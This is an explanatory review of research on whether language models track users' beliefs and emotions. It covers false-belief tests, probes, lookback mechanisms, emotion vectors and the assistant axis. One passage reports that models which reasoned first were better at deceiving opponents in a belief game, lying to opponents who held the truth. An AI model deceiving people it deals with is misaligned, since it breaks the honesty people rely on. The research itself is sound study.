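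The results don't quite support Zou's conclusion that models lack "a complete or consistent mental model of the human user". To reply that the 10 per cent figure is a myth, ChatGPT has to detect that the user has brought it up, and the small drop for Mary's beliefs suggests that newer models can usually report a false belief. A simpler explanation is that developers train chatbots to correct misinformation, so they correct a user's false claim instead of acknowledging that the user believes it. The failure is still a practical problem, because a doctor who wants to help a patient with a mistaken belief, for example, usually has to acknowledge the belief first.

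Measuring the revealed belief is one way to test Zou's conclusion. Suppose Biscuit's owner writes that a grade 3 murmur means three months to live, then asks for help planning the summer. If the chatbot warns that the owner might cancel a holiday for no reason, it has used the mistaken belief to predict what the owner will do. If it only adds that murmurs are often harmless, it may have stored nothing about the owner's belief.

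Adapting an explanation also requires deciding what to leave out. Ackerman's game tests a simple form of this, since the model should tell its teammate only what the teammate doesn't already correctly believe. When models didn't reason in writing first, their most common mistake was to tell when they should have passed. In a chat, the same mistake would mean explaining things the user already knows. Models that reasoned first were much better at passing when they should. They were also better at deceiving opponents, giving up half a point to lie to an opponent who believed the truth and staying quiet when an opponent was already wrong.

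### What a pass or a failure can prove

Saxena and colleagues cite two conditions for a valid test of theory of mind. The test must require the model to separate someone else's mental state from its own knowledge, and it must rule out simpler explanations such as keyword matching. The standard stories meet the first condition but often fail the second, because similar stories are common in training data and words such as "thinks" can hint at the answer. SimpleToM avoids such words, and Ackerman's game puts the beliefs in an unfamiliar setting, so success on these tests is better evidence of theory of mind than success on the story about David and Marta's wine.

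A model may also pass a theory-of-mind test by using an ability that isn't specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found one such ability, the general detection of mismatches with reality, mainly in one Qwen model. If theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and predict behaviour from them, a general mechanism is enough, as long as it still does this reliably when the story changes.

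Failures are just as hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did poorly at judging Mary's behaviour until it was reminded of what she knew, so its first score understated its ability. ChatGPT's response to the brain myth may reflect a habit of correcting people. Ullman's altered stories are stronger evidence of a real failure, because a model that tracked what the person could see should have taken into account that the bag was transparent.

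Defenders of the models reply that people fail altered versions too, and nobody concludes from this that people have no theory of mind. That is a good reason not to treat one failure as decisive. Even on Trott and colleagues' unaltered stories, people got about 17 per cent of the answers wrong, probably in part because some weren't paying attention. But people and models may fail for different reasons. A person may answer wrongly after skimming past the word "transparent", whereas a model that registers the word and still answers "chocolate" may be repeating the ending of a familiar story.

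Comparing which stories people and models get wrong would help to distinguish these cases. In Trott and colleagues' data, the best model's log odds explained only 26 per cent of the variation between passages in people's answers. Some of the rest is noise, but the passages that were difficult for the models probably differed from those that were difficult for people.

### From story characters to users

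A story gives the model most of what it needs to work out a character's beliefs. The narrator says what happened and who was in the room, and the reader can trust the narrator. Users rarely mention what they have missed, because they don't know they missed it. Biscuit's owner will not write, "I left before the vet explained the grading scale," so the model has to infer from a strange remark about three months that the owner missed the explanation.

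A chat also has no narrator to say what is true. If the owner writes that the vet recommended surgery, the vet may have done so, or the owner may have misunderstood. To be accurate, a model would represent this as the owner's account of what the vet said, but for most purposes it can treat the statement as fact, because the difference matters only when the account turns out to be wrong.

The model's own replies also change what the user believes. If the model explains the grading scale and the owner understands, the owner no longer holds the old belief, and a later reply that corrects it again would be out of date. In a standard false-belief story, the model only observes. Ackerman's game is closer to a chat because the model can inform its teammate, but each scenario ends after one action.

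Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether improvement on story tests carries over to conversations. They took GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, applied prompting and training methods that raise scores on story tests, and then ran the improved models in simulated chats with users.

None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement in maths, coding or editing tasks. The gains were clearer in emotional support, where the best prompts raised GPT-4o's overall rating in counselling conversations from 7.37 to 7.58. Extra training made Llama significantly worse on some measures of safety and ethics.

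The researchers also had 100 people chat about a problem of their choice, such as academic pressure, and rank the replies of the different versions. The participants' rankings hardly agreed, and they didn't significantly prefer the improved versions in either model family. A higher score on stories is therefore a poor guide to whether users will notice a difference. But the study doesn't show that theory of mind is useless in conversation, because a user with a maths problem may not need the chatbot to track many beliefs.

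## How does a model work out what someone believes?

A model that passes a false-belief test may have represented the character's belief separately from the true state of the world, or it may have used a shortcut. Researchers first looked for these separate representations with probes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" is now false, but Noor still believes it unless she saw the swap.

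For each attention head, the researchers trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it. Many of the truth probes were accurate. Most of the belief probes did no better than guessing, but those for a small group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 per cent accurate. For some heads, a single probe could also distinguish the four combinations of true or false and believed or not believed.

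They then steered Mistral, which had answered 33 per cent of false-belief questions correctly without steering. Pushing its activations towards "Noor believes this" made almost no difference. Pushing them towards "Noor believes this and it is false" raised the score to 66 per cent but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95 to 85 per cent. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same push raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47 to 74 per cent, but the share of stories in which the model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. At least in DeepSeek, the push seems to have favoured the outdated answer whether or not Noor saw the swap.

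*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) probed 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families on the same kind of story. Even in the smallest model, with 70 million weights, a probe could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the statement was true. This information was generally present from the first layers, so the probe may be picking up a shallow cue, such as which milk the story mentions last. Beliefs became readable only in the middle layers, with about 60 per cent accuracy in the 12-billion-weight Pythia and 80 per cent in the 13-billion-weight Llama-2. Chat tuning improved accuracy by up to 29 per cent in the smaller models but made little difference in the largest, 70-billion-weight model.

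The representations of belief were also fragile. Putting ten random tokens before the statement made the character's belief harder to read, while the true state remained easy to read. Steering helped more than it had in the earlier study. In the chat version of the 13-billion-weight Llama-2, it raised the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly from 47 to 91 per cent. Pushing the model towards the outdated answer could not have produced this gain, but pushing it towards correct answers in general might have.

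### How a lookback works

Probes can find a belief in a model's activations without showing how the model worked it out. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps in Llama-3-70B. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is told that characters know only what they did or saw. It should therefore answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

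According to the study, the model answers the question about Carla in four steps.

1. It labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second. The researchers call these labels *ordering IDs*. For the characters and containers, they sit at the words' own tokens in layers 20 to 34.

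2. It binds the labels together. By layers 33 to 38, the activations at "coffee" contain the labels for Carla and the cup as well as coffee's own label.

3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token. Attention there finds the earlier token with matching labels, which is "coffee", and brings back its label, "second drink".

4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses "second drink" to find the right token again, and this time it brings back the word "coffee".

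The third and fourth steps are both *lookbacks*, in which the model puts one copy of a label beside information it may need (the *address*) and another where it will need that information (the *pointer*). A token whose address matches the pointer gets a high attention score. The researchers suggest that training favours this arrangement because the model processes the story before the questions appear, and labelling everything is easier than answering every possible question in advance.

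The best evidence is a patching experiment in which the model gave an answer that was correct for neither story. The researchers started with a story in which the answer to a question about Carla's cup is coffee, the second drink. They paired it with a story that has different drinks and introduces Carla and her cup first, so the answer is tea, the first drink. They then copied the activations at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied a layer after 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if those activations already contained the word. When they copied a layer between 34 and 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story, so the copied activations must have carried "first drink" and not the word "tea".

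Another experiment changed the labels but not the words by reversing the order of the two sentences, so that beer became the second drink and coffee the first. The researchers then replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with those at the same words in the reversed one. Doing this in layers 33 to 38 changed the answer about Carla's cup from coffee to beer.

### When one character can see another

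If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, then Bob knows what is in the cup, and the answer about him should change from "unknown" to "coffee". The study found that the model handles this with a third lookback. The model creates a label at the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use a copy of that label to retrieve information about the person observed.

To test this, the researchers took activations from a story in which one character could see the other and copied them into a story in which that character could not. Copying only the activations for the sentence about visibility changed the model's answer when done at layers 10 to 23. Copying only those for the tokens after it, including the question, worked after layer 31. In the layers between, neither worked alone, but copying both did. A lookback would behave this way, because changing only the address or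 only the pointer leaves the two mismatched. The researchers are less sure what the lookback retrieves, but they suspect it is Carla's ordering ID, which would let the model answer for Bob by looking up what Carla did.

The labels tie each piece of information to the right person, which is good evidence that the model's state is structured in at least one respect. But the model seems to work out what Bob believes only when a question requires it. Before then, its activations represent the relevant facts, such as who filled which container, but perhaps not Bob's belief itself. A probe applied in the middle of a chat could therefore miss a user's belief that the model could easily work out if needed.

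The restaurant stories are a limited test of belief because no character in them is ever wrong. Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no idea, so the model never has to distinguish a false belief from the facts. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same steps in stories like Noor's, where the character can be wrong, but they could not repeat all their experiments on those stories. The labels also occupied different directions in the activations.

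The experiments gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the smaller models tested could not do the task reliably enough to study. When the researchers added a third character, all three larger models could still do the task if no character could see another, but none consistently handled statements about who could see whom.

### Anna's blue cup

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies how models handle a conflict between belief and fact. The models read "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and had to complete a sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup's true colour. The researchers searched for small sets of directions along which swapping activations changed the answer as predicted.

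One set of directions controlled the colour in the answer. When found using only questions about Anna's belief, these directions still had 87 to 95 per cent of their usual effect on questions about the real cup. The model therefore seems to use the same slot for the colour someone believes the cup to be and for its real colour. A second set, at the end of the question, controlled which of the two colours the model gave. Swapping in these directions from a sentence about someone's belief made the model answer "blue" where it would have answered "red", even though that sentence was about a different object in a third colour. Removing them from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96 per cent to zero.

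The slot also worked in much the same way whether the text stated a belief or the model had to infer it from what the character had seen. This is relevant to chatbots because users state some of their beliefs and only hint at others.

The directions that selected belief were largely separate from those that selected reality. According to the researchers, a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), found the same arrangement for fiction, hypothetical situations and other times. The model may therefore handle "Anna thinks the cup is blue" much like "in the film, the cup is blue", rather than treating beliefs as special.

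### Food trucks, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues adapted a comparison from developmental psychology to test whether models use anything specific to minds to solve false-belief tasks. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before its owner, Bob, drives it to Juniper Lane, so her belief about its location is out of date. In the matching story, someone photographs the truck before it moves. The photograph is also out of date, but has no mind. In the control versions, Alice sees the truck move, or the photographer takes the picture after the move.

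The third version was a few lines of Python code. The instruction `b = a.copy()` makes `b` a separate copy of the list `a`, so `b` keeps its contents if `a` changes later. With `b = a`, the same list gets a second name, so any change to `a` also appears in `b`. `b` corresponds to the Alice who left in the first case and the Alice who stayed in the second.

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads. The researchers ran two prompts, a source and a target, and replaced one head's output at the last token of the target with that head's output from the source. They compared three kinds of prompt pair: those that differed only in whether the belief, photograph or list was out of date, those that differed only in the correct answer, and those that differed in both.

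Two prompts can differ in whether Alice's belief is out of date and still have the same answer. In the source prompt, the truck moves from Elm to Juniper and Alice doesn't see it move, so she would look on Elm. In the target prompt, the truck moves from Juniper to Elm and she sees it move, so she would also look on Elm. If a head carries only the information that the belief is out of date, copying its output from the source into the target should push the answer towards Juniper, the truck's old location in the target prompt, which is wrong for both prompts.

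The *causal mediation score* measures how far it does so:

s = [f(patched, c) − f(patched, t)] − [f(original, c) − f(original, t)]

Here t is the correct answer to the target prompt (Elm) and c is the answer that the copied information should favour (Juniper). The function f gives an answer's logit, the raw value that the model converts into a probability. The score s measures how much the replacement narrows or reverses the correct answer's lead. Suppose the original logits are 12 for Elm and 7 for Juniper, and the replacement changes them to 10 and 9. Then s = (9 − 10) − (7 − 12) = 4. A head with no influence on the choice would have a score of zero.

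### Two groups of heads

The heads with large scores formed two groups. One group, mainly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether Alice's belief was out of date, a mismatch the researchers call *divergence*. The other group, mainly in layers 36 to 46, responded to the answer itself. Across all 1,920 heads, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated (r = 0.21).

When both divergence and the answer changed, each head's score was close to the sum of its scores from the two separate experiments, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for divergence scores alone and 0.72 for answer scores alone. The second model, Gemma-2-27B, also had an earlier and a later group of heads, and its correlation with the sum was 0.99. This is good evidence that the heads serve the same functions when both things change. It does not mean that the model adds two independent results to reach its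 answer, and another experiment suggests that the earlier heads influence what the later ones retrieve.

In false-belief stories, the later heads gave 11.5 per cent of their attention to the old location and 3.5 per cent to the current one. In true-belief stories, they attended more to the current location. The researchers took activations from a point in the model just before most of these heads and computed the average difference between the two kinds of story. Subtracting a multiple of this difference in false-belief stories made the heads attend more to the current location, and adding it in true-belief stories made them attend more to the old one.

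The answers changed less than the attention did. Accuracy fell from 93 to 64 per cent on true-belief stories, but only from 97 to 94 per cent on false-belief stories. Undoing the change in the heads' queries reversed 58 per cent of the shift in the logits on true-belief stories and 21 per cent on false-belief stories. Much of the signal must therefore reach the answer by other routes.

### How much beliefs share with code

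The same heads tended to matter in all three versions. With negative scores counted as zero, the correlation between divergence scores was 0.90 for beliefs and code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. If the model relied on something specific to minds here, one would not expect beliefs to resemble copied lists this closely, or more closely than they resemble photographs.

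Shared heads could still do different things in each version, so the researchers also tested steering. For each version, they found the direction in 22 divergence heads that separated outdated cases from current ones. They then steered all three versions with each direction, measured the shift towards the other answer, and subtracted the shift from a random push of the same size. The table gives the result as a percentage of the shift from the version's own direction.

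| Source of the direction | Effect on beliefs | Effect on photographs | Effect on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The direction from photographs changed answers about Alice slightly more than the direction from beliefs did. Transfer was much weaker in other cases, especially between code and photographs. The heads therefore share much, but not all, of their signal across the three versions.

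In the stories about beliefs and photographs, the outdated answer is always mentioned first, so the researchers also had to rule out that the heads were only signalling "first answer". In code, the answer's position can vary independently of whether the answer is outdated. There, the divergence heads' outputs matched the distinction between copies and second names much better than they matched positions, and the heads still affected the answer when its position was the same in both prompts.

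### Is anything left for minds?

Sahin and colleagues conclude that their evidence favours general mechanisms over memorised stories or mechanisms specialised for beliefs. Memorisation fits the results poorly, because we would not expect a model that had memorised the plot of false-belief tests to use the same heads for Python. The case against specialised mechanisms is weaker, and the researchers say that some circuits could still be specific to beliefs.

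Any knowledge specific to minds would be most useful earlier in the process, when the model works out whether Alice saw the truck move. The experiments that scored the heads could easily have missed it, because they intervened only at the last token, after the model had processed the whole story and could already have worked this out. The order of events is enough to determine what a photograph shows, but to work out what Alice believes, the model also has to use the fact that people learn by seeing things. In the story about dyed hair, it has to use the fact that a friend can learn the new colour from a phone call. The visibility lookback in Llama is a candidate for a mechanism specific to minds, although it too could turn out to be general.

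Research on how belief tracking develops fits the idea that models build it from more general parts. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested the Olmo2 and Pythia model families at different stages of training. The models generally learned to track the situation in a story before they succeeded at false-belief tasks. But even the 13-billion-weight Olmo2 sometimes mixed characters up. When it was asked about a character who always knew where an item was, what the other character knew influenced its answer.

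Studies suggest that the human brain works differently. According to research that Sahin and colleagues cite, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to the same content in outdated photographs, maps or signs. Researchers usually take this to mean that part of the brain is dedicated to thinking about minds, though some disagree. Activity in this area also reflects what someone believes but not whether the belief is true. By contrast, Qwen's divergence heads signal whether a belief is out of date but carry little information about the answer.

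The comparison is loose, however, because a brain scan measures how strongly an area responds, while the causal mediation score measures how interfering with a head changes the answer. A brain area could respond more strongly to beliefs and still be needed for photographs.

### What general machinery can and can't do

General machinery is enough for theory of mind if it tracks beliefs reliably. But if Biscuit's owner and the vet hold different mistaken beliefs, a signal that means only "out of date" doesn't identify which belief belongs to whom. For that, the model needs labels attached to people, like those in the restaurant stories. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms may work together, with divergence heads selecting the stored or current version and a lookback retrieving the right word. To test this, they propose stories in which two characters remember different things.

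In their code experiments, when `b` was a copy, the divergence heads marked it as separate from `a` even if the researchers asked about an element that had not changed. If the heads treat people the same way, they will mark Alice as out of date about everything once she leaves. This would not affect the model's answer about where she would look for something nobody has moved, because the old and current locations are the same, but it could lead the model to tell her things she already knows. Some of the models in Ackerman's game seemed to make this mistake by informing any teammate who had left the room, although he tested different models and did not examine their activations.

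All these findings come from very simple stories and from open models that are much weaker than today's best chatbots. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates, each with a single change. They did not test characters who learn one thing and then hear another, as a chatbot's user may do several times in one conversation.

The models were also answering direct questions about beliefs. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues propose changing a model's representation of a belief while the model plays a game such as Hanabi, a card game in which players have to consider what their partners know. They know of no one who has done this. Researchers could run a similar experiment on a chatbot by altering whatever in the model marks the owner's idea of grade 3 as mistaken, then checking whether the chatbot stops correcting that idea.

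## Is the user represented separately from the assistant, and does the picture last?

In a chat, the model writes one participant's lines and reads the other's, and the two may be in very different moods. If a dog owner writes in a panic, a good reply is calm, so the model has to represent both moods and keep track of whose is whose. It also has to keep its representation of the owner's panic, or be able to recover it, if the next few messages are about dog food.

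The most detailed study of how a large chatbot does this is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting *emotion vector* works like a probe. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

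### A worried user and a calm reply

To separate the user's emotion from the Assistant's, the researchers wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different mood. In one, a user mentions weeks of sharp chest pains and is sure they are nothing to worry about. The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the full stop near the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of readings were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases. The readings at the colon also predicted the emotional tone of the reply better than those at the full stop (r = 0.87 against 0.59).

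The vectors switch from one participant's emotion to the other's when the turn changes. Eight messages are too few for precise figures, but the contrast is large.

But the emotion vectors don't always match the speaker's feelings. In another test, a user feels great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, even on the user's cheerful words. The vector reflected the danger of the situation rather than the user's mood.

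### Four kinds of probe

The emotion vectors don't show what happens to the model's representation of the owner's panic while it writes its calm reply. To find out, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, with a randomly chosen emotion for each, such as an excited person and a melancholy AI. Because the two emotions vary independently, the dialogues with an excited person include AIs with every emotion, and averaging over them removes the effect of the AI's emotion. The researchers could then compute a direction for either participant's emotion from either participant's tokens, which gives four kinds of probe.

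| | User's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| **Read from the user's tokens** | present speaker | other speaker |
| **Read from the Assistant's tokens** | other speaker | present speaker |

The two present-speaker probes were very similar, so the direction for an angry user during the user's turn is close to the direction for an angry Assistant during the Assistant's turn. The two other-speaker probes were also very similar to each other. But the present-speaker and other-speaker directions for the same emotion were nearly at right angles, so a model can represent "the present speaker is calm" and "the other speaker is panicking" at the same token with little interference. When the user writes again, the user becomes the present speaker and the Assistant becomes the other speaker.

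The researchers repeated the analysis with "Person 1" and "Person 2" in place of the human and the Assistant, and got highly similar directions. The arrangement therefore isn't specific to chatbots, and the model probably learned it in pretraining from dialogues of all kinds. They found no significant representations specific to the user or the Assistant, but they can't rule them out.

The other-speaker directions are harder to interpret. An Assistant answering an angry person may apologise whatever its own mood, so a direction computed from the Assistant's tokens could partly reflect apologetic wording. Sofroniew and colleagues say that these directions seem to partly capture how the present speaker might react to the other's emotion. A classifier trained only on the text of the replies would show how much of the user's emotion can be predicted from the wording alone.

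### Slots that belong to nobody

Personality traits follow a similar pattern in another model, Qwen3-32B. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave the model descriptions of eight characters in a row, each with a trait such as patience or ambition. At the end of a sentence, their probe could recover the traits of both the current and previous characters from two largely separate sets of directions, which they call *slots*. The same slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. Neither slot was reserved for the user or the assistant, although characters described by the user stayed readable for longer. The results were the same when the user and the assistant each described themselves in one of their turns.

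Bogdan and Lindsey also tested what the model uses the slots for. Suppose a list says that Alice is tall and then that Bob is cool. The model uses the copy of Alice's information at Bob's tokens to work out who came after Alice, or whether two neighbours on the list have opposite traits. But when the question was whether anyone on the list was tall, changing the information at Alice's own tokens had an effect, while changing the copy had virtually none. Similarly, a probe might detect the owner's panic in the tokens of a reply even if the model looks back at the owner's message whenever it needs that information.

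Newer models may be better at using information about two people at once. Most models Bogdan and Lindsey tested struggled with sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", which encourage a model to attach two people to one word. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

Some models represent a user's message mainly as not their own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message, so that only the markers around it differed. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the model's own message and someone else's kept its full size to the end of the message, while the difference between a user message and a system message halved.

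This is compatible with a model using the same emotion directions for any speaker. The model could track whose calm it is by combining a representation that the present speaker is calm with one that marks the message as its own. Li and colleagues tested only open models, so their study doesn't establish whether Claude has such a mark.

### Finding the right person again

Users also write about other people, whose feelings differ from their own. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. When a word such as "her" referred back to a calm friend, the "calm" vector was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

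The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when the text mentions that person, much as the lookbacks in the restaurant stories retrieve a drink. It therefore doesn't have to represent everyone's emotion at every token.

### The search for a lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's activations that would track a speaker's mood at every token, even while a person saddened by bad news, for example, was discussing a sales report. They generated dialogues that begin by describing a character's emotional state. The character then expresses the emotion, hides it, or does something unrelated to it. They trained a classifier on the activations to choose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time.

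| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Talks about other people | 83% |

The classifier scored lowest on neutral topics, where it had to detect a lasting mood without help from emotional subject matter, but it still did well above chance. It failed when the researchers ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents. The highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content, and even their scores were very low. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. Testing it on held-out dialogues would not have revealed this, because they came from the same source and had the same quirks.

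They suggest two ways a model could still keep track of a lasting mood. It might represent the mood nonlinearly, in a form that a linear classifier can't read. Or the mood might be implicit in the *keys* and *values* that attention stores for earlier tokens. Keys help determine each token's relevance, and values hold the information to be copied. In that case, the model could recall the user's mood when it needs to, without representing it the rest of the time.

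The representation of a mood does persist over a short stretch of text. In one test, a user says that their marriage has been going either really well or really badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, the "happy" vector's activation stayed slightly higher throughout the party description when the marriage was going well. The gap was much larger at the colon after "Assistant", where the model has to select what kind of reply to write.

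### A belief after a change of subject

*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (Kamdar, 2025), a small independent experiment, tested whether models recall users' beliefs in this way. It used a compressed version of Qwen3-8B and 121 facts that people often get wrong, such as whether honey goes bad. GPT-5-mini played users who believed a claim, rejected it or were unsure, but never said so outright. After three to six turns about something else, the user returned to the subject with a neutral question.

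At the end of that question, a probe identified the user's belief 81.7 per cent of the time, on facts that were not in its training data. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 57.9 per cent, and guessing would score 33. The probe and the classifier had been much closer straight after the user's first message, at 93.1 and 86.4 per cent. The change of subject made the test harder for a classifier that only counts words.

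Kamdar then blocked attention from the last token to the user's original message in every layer and retrained the probe. Its accuracy fell to between 38 and 40 per cent, while a separate probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80 per cent. This makes sense because training data can supply the fact that honey doesn't spoil, but only the conversation contains this user's belief about it. The result suggests the model represents the user's belief separately from the facts, as a structured state would, and retrieves it by attending to the original message.

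The last token could still attend to everything after the original message, so the later tokens apparently carried little of the belief forward in a form that a linear probe could read. As Kamdar notes, this doesn't prove that there was no lasting state. The experiment also doesn't show that the model acted on the belief. Steering along the difference between believing and rejecting a claim had no reliable effect on the model's answers, and the direction of this difference was largely unrelated from one fact to another.

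Models may represent users' feelings in a similar way. Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Is Not External Knowledge*, treat a user's emotional state as something a model infers from a few scattered clues, which stay relevant after the topic changes. In each model they studied, they used activation patching to locate a small set of attention heads that help route such clues.

### When someone else takes over the keyboard

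A model that looks back at the conversation for its picture of the user has to update that picture by giving earlier messages less weight. It can't overwrite an old entry, because those messages are still there. The clearest test of how well it does this is a conversation where the old evidence is about someone else.

The small independent project that tested age probes on Llama-3.2-3B also used chats, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the first two user messages come from one age group and the next three from another. In some chats, the user announces the change, as when a child who has been asking about dinosaurs says that his mother is taking over the computer. The probe switched to the new age group almost immediately after an announcement, but took up to two turns on average without one.

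A commenter on the project suggested that the probe may have been responding to the topic, or to the words added to prompt a guess about age, and asked for results on other kinds of conversation. The concern is serious because the subject of one unannounced chat jumps from a teddy bear to an office memo about project deadlines. The probe was also trained on TalkTuner's chats, where the wording reveals users' ages. The announced example is a little better because the mother keeps asking about dinosaurs, but she also says she is the child's mother. The researcher counted turns only until the probe first gave the new age group, so a brief fluctuation would count as recognition.

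Models can also be slow to update, as the study of verbalized assumptions found with users who stopped seeking validation halfway through a chat. Some lag is reasonable while the same person is writing, because what they wanted earlier is evidence of what they want now, but it isn't reasonable after a child hands the chat over to his mother. A model that gave more weight to recent messages would treat both cases alike, so a good experiment would compare them using the same probe and topic.

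### The assistant axis

Researchers have studied the Assistant's character in more depth than the model's picture of the user. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats a persona as a behavioural disposition, and a *persona vector* is the corresponding direction in the activations. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the vector is a difference between two averages, and developers can use it to monitor or suppress a character trait.

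Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default Assistant, and their order along this dimension was nearly the same in all three models. The *assistant axis* is the direction from the average role to the default Assistant. Part of it seems to exist before post-training, because base models steered towards the Assistant end more often described themselves as something like a therapist or a consultant.

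The direction is consistent, but a model's position along it can change during a conversation. In simulated chats, models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but it was a poor predictor of how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). The Assistant's persona therefore depends heavily on the user's latest message, although that message itself depends on the conversation so far.

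In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ran two preliminary experiments on how the persona persists between replies. They used Qwen 3 32B and a conversation that gradually leads the Assistant to describe itself as conscious. In one experiment, they edited the stored keys and values for the Assistant's earlier turns, pushing them towards the default Assistant, but left the text unchanged. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. The persona must therefore come at least partly from attention to earlier activations.

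In the other experiment, they kept the model near the Assistant end of the axis only while it was writing, which barely changed the readings on the user's messages. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the same axis to represent the user during the user's turns, but the readings could also reflect the subject of the messages. Having very different users ask about AI consciousness would help separate the two explanations.

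### Is there a user axis?

The closest thing to a user axis so far is the *user role vector*. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models, mainly Qwen 3.5 9B, reflect on real chats from the user's point of view and then from the assistant's, and took the difference between the average activations. Steering Qwen along this vector made the requests it wrote shorter and more casual. The vector pointed modestly away from most assistant-like traits, such as being accommodating or cooperative.

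This vector represents writing as a user in general, rather than the particular user in a chat. When Jeong and colleagues gave the model a profile of a specific person to play, strong steering made that person's characteristics less distinct. Activation along the vector also declined over a conversation in which the model played the user. The "default user" that Holmov and colleagues found is similarly generic.

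Nobody seems to have found an axis for users as consistent as the assistant axis. This may be because post-training teaches a model to play one character, the Assistant, while its users vary widely. The model's activations can usefully represent how close it is to that character, but there is no standard user to compare each user with. Directions for traits such as age or income describe a particular user better than a single axis could.

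### What shared machinery means for simulation theory

Claude uses shared emotion directions to represent a user's fear during the user's turn and the Assistant's fear during the Assistant's turn. The dialogues between Person 1 and Person 2 suggest that the model can represent any speaker this way, and that the Assistant is one of those speakers. Simulation theory starts from someone who uses their own mind to model others. The model seems to have no such starting point, so the shared directions may not support the theory.

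The gap between present-speaker and other-speaker directions is a more direct problem for simulation theory. If the model worked out the owner's feelings by putting itself in the owner's place, we would expect the panic to appear along the present-speaker direction while the model prepared its reply. Instead, the user's emotion has its own direction, which looks more like a record that the other person is panicking. Such a record is part of a structured state to which the model could apply learned rules, as in theory-theory. However, the probes came from averages over many dialogues, so they could have missed a brief re-enactment of the panic.

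These experiments concern emotions that users have already shown, but a simulation would also have to forecast their reaction to the next reply. The other-speaker directions could be used to test for this. If the reading for the owner moved from panic to relief while the model was writing that Biscuit's murmur is harmless, before the owner answered, that would be evidence of a forecast. The existing probes may not be suitable, because they were trained on dialogues in which each speaker had one assigned emotion throughout. Researchers would need to train new ones on dialogues where a reply changes how someone feels.

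### Does a picture rebuilt on demand count as a user model?

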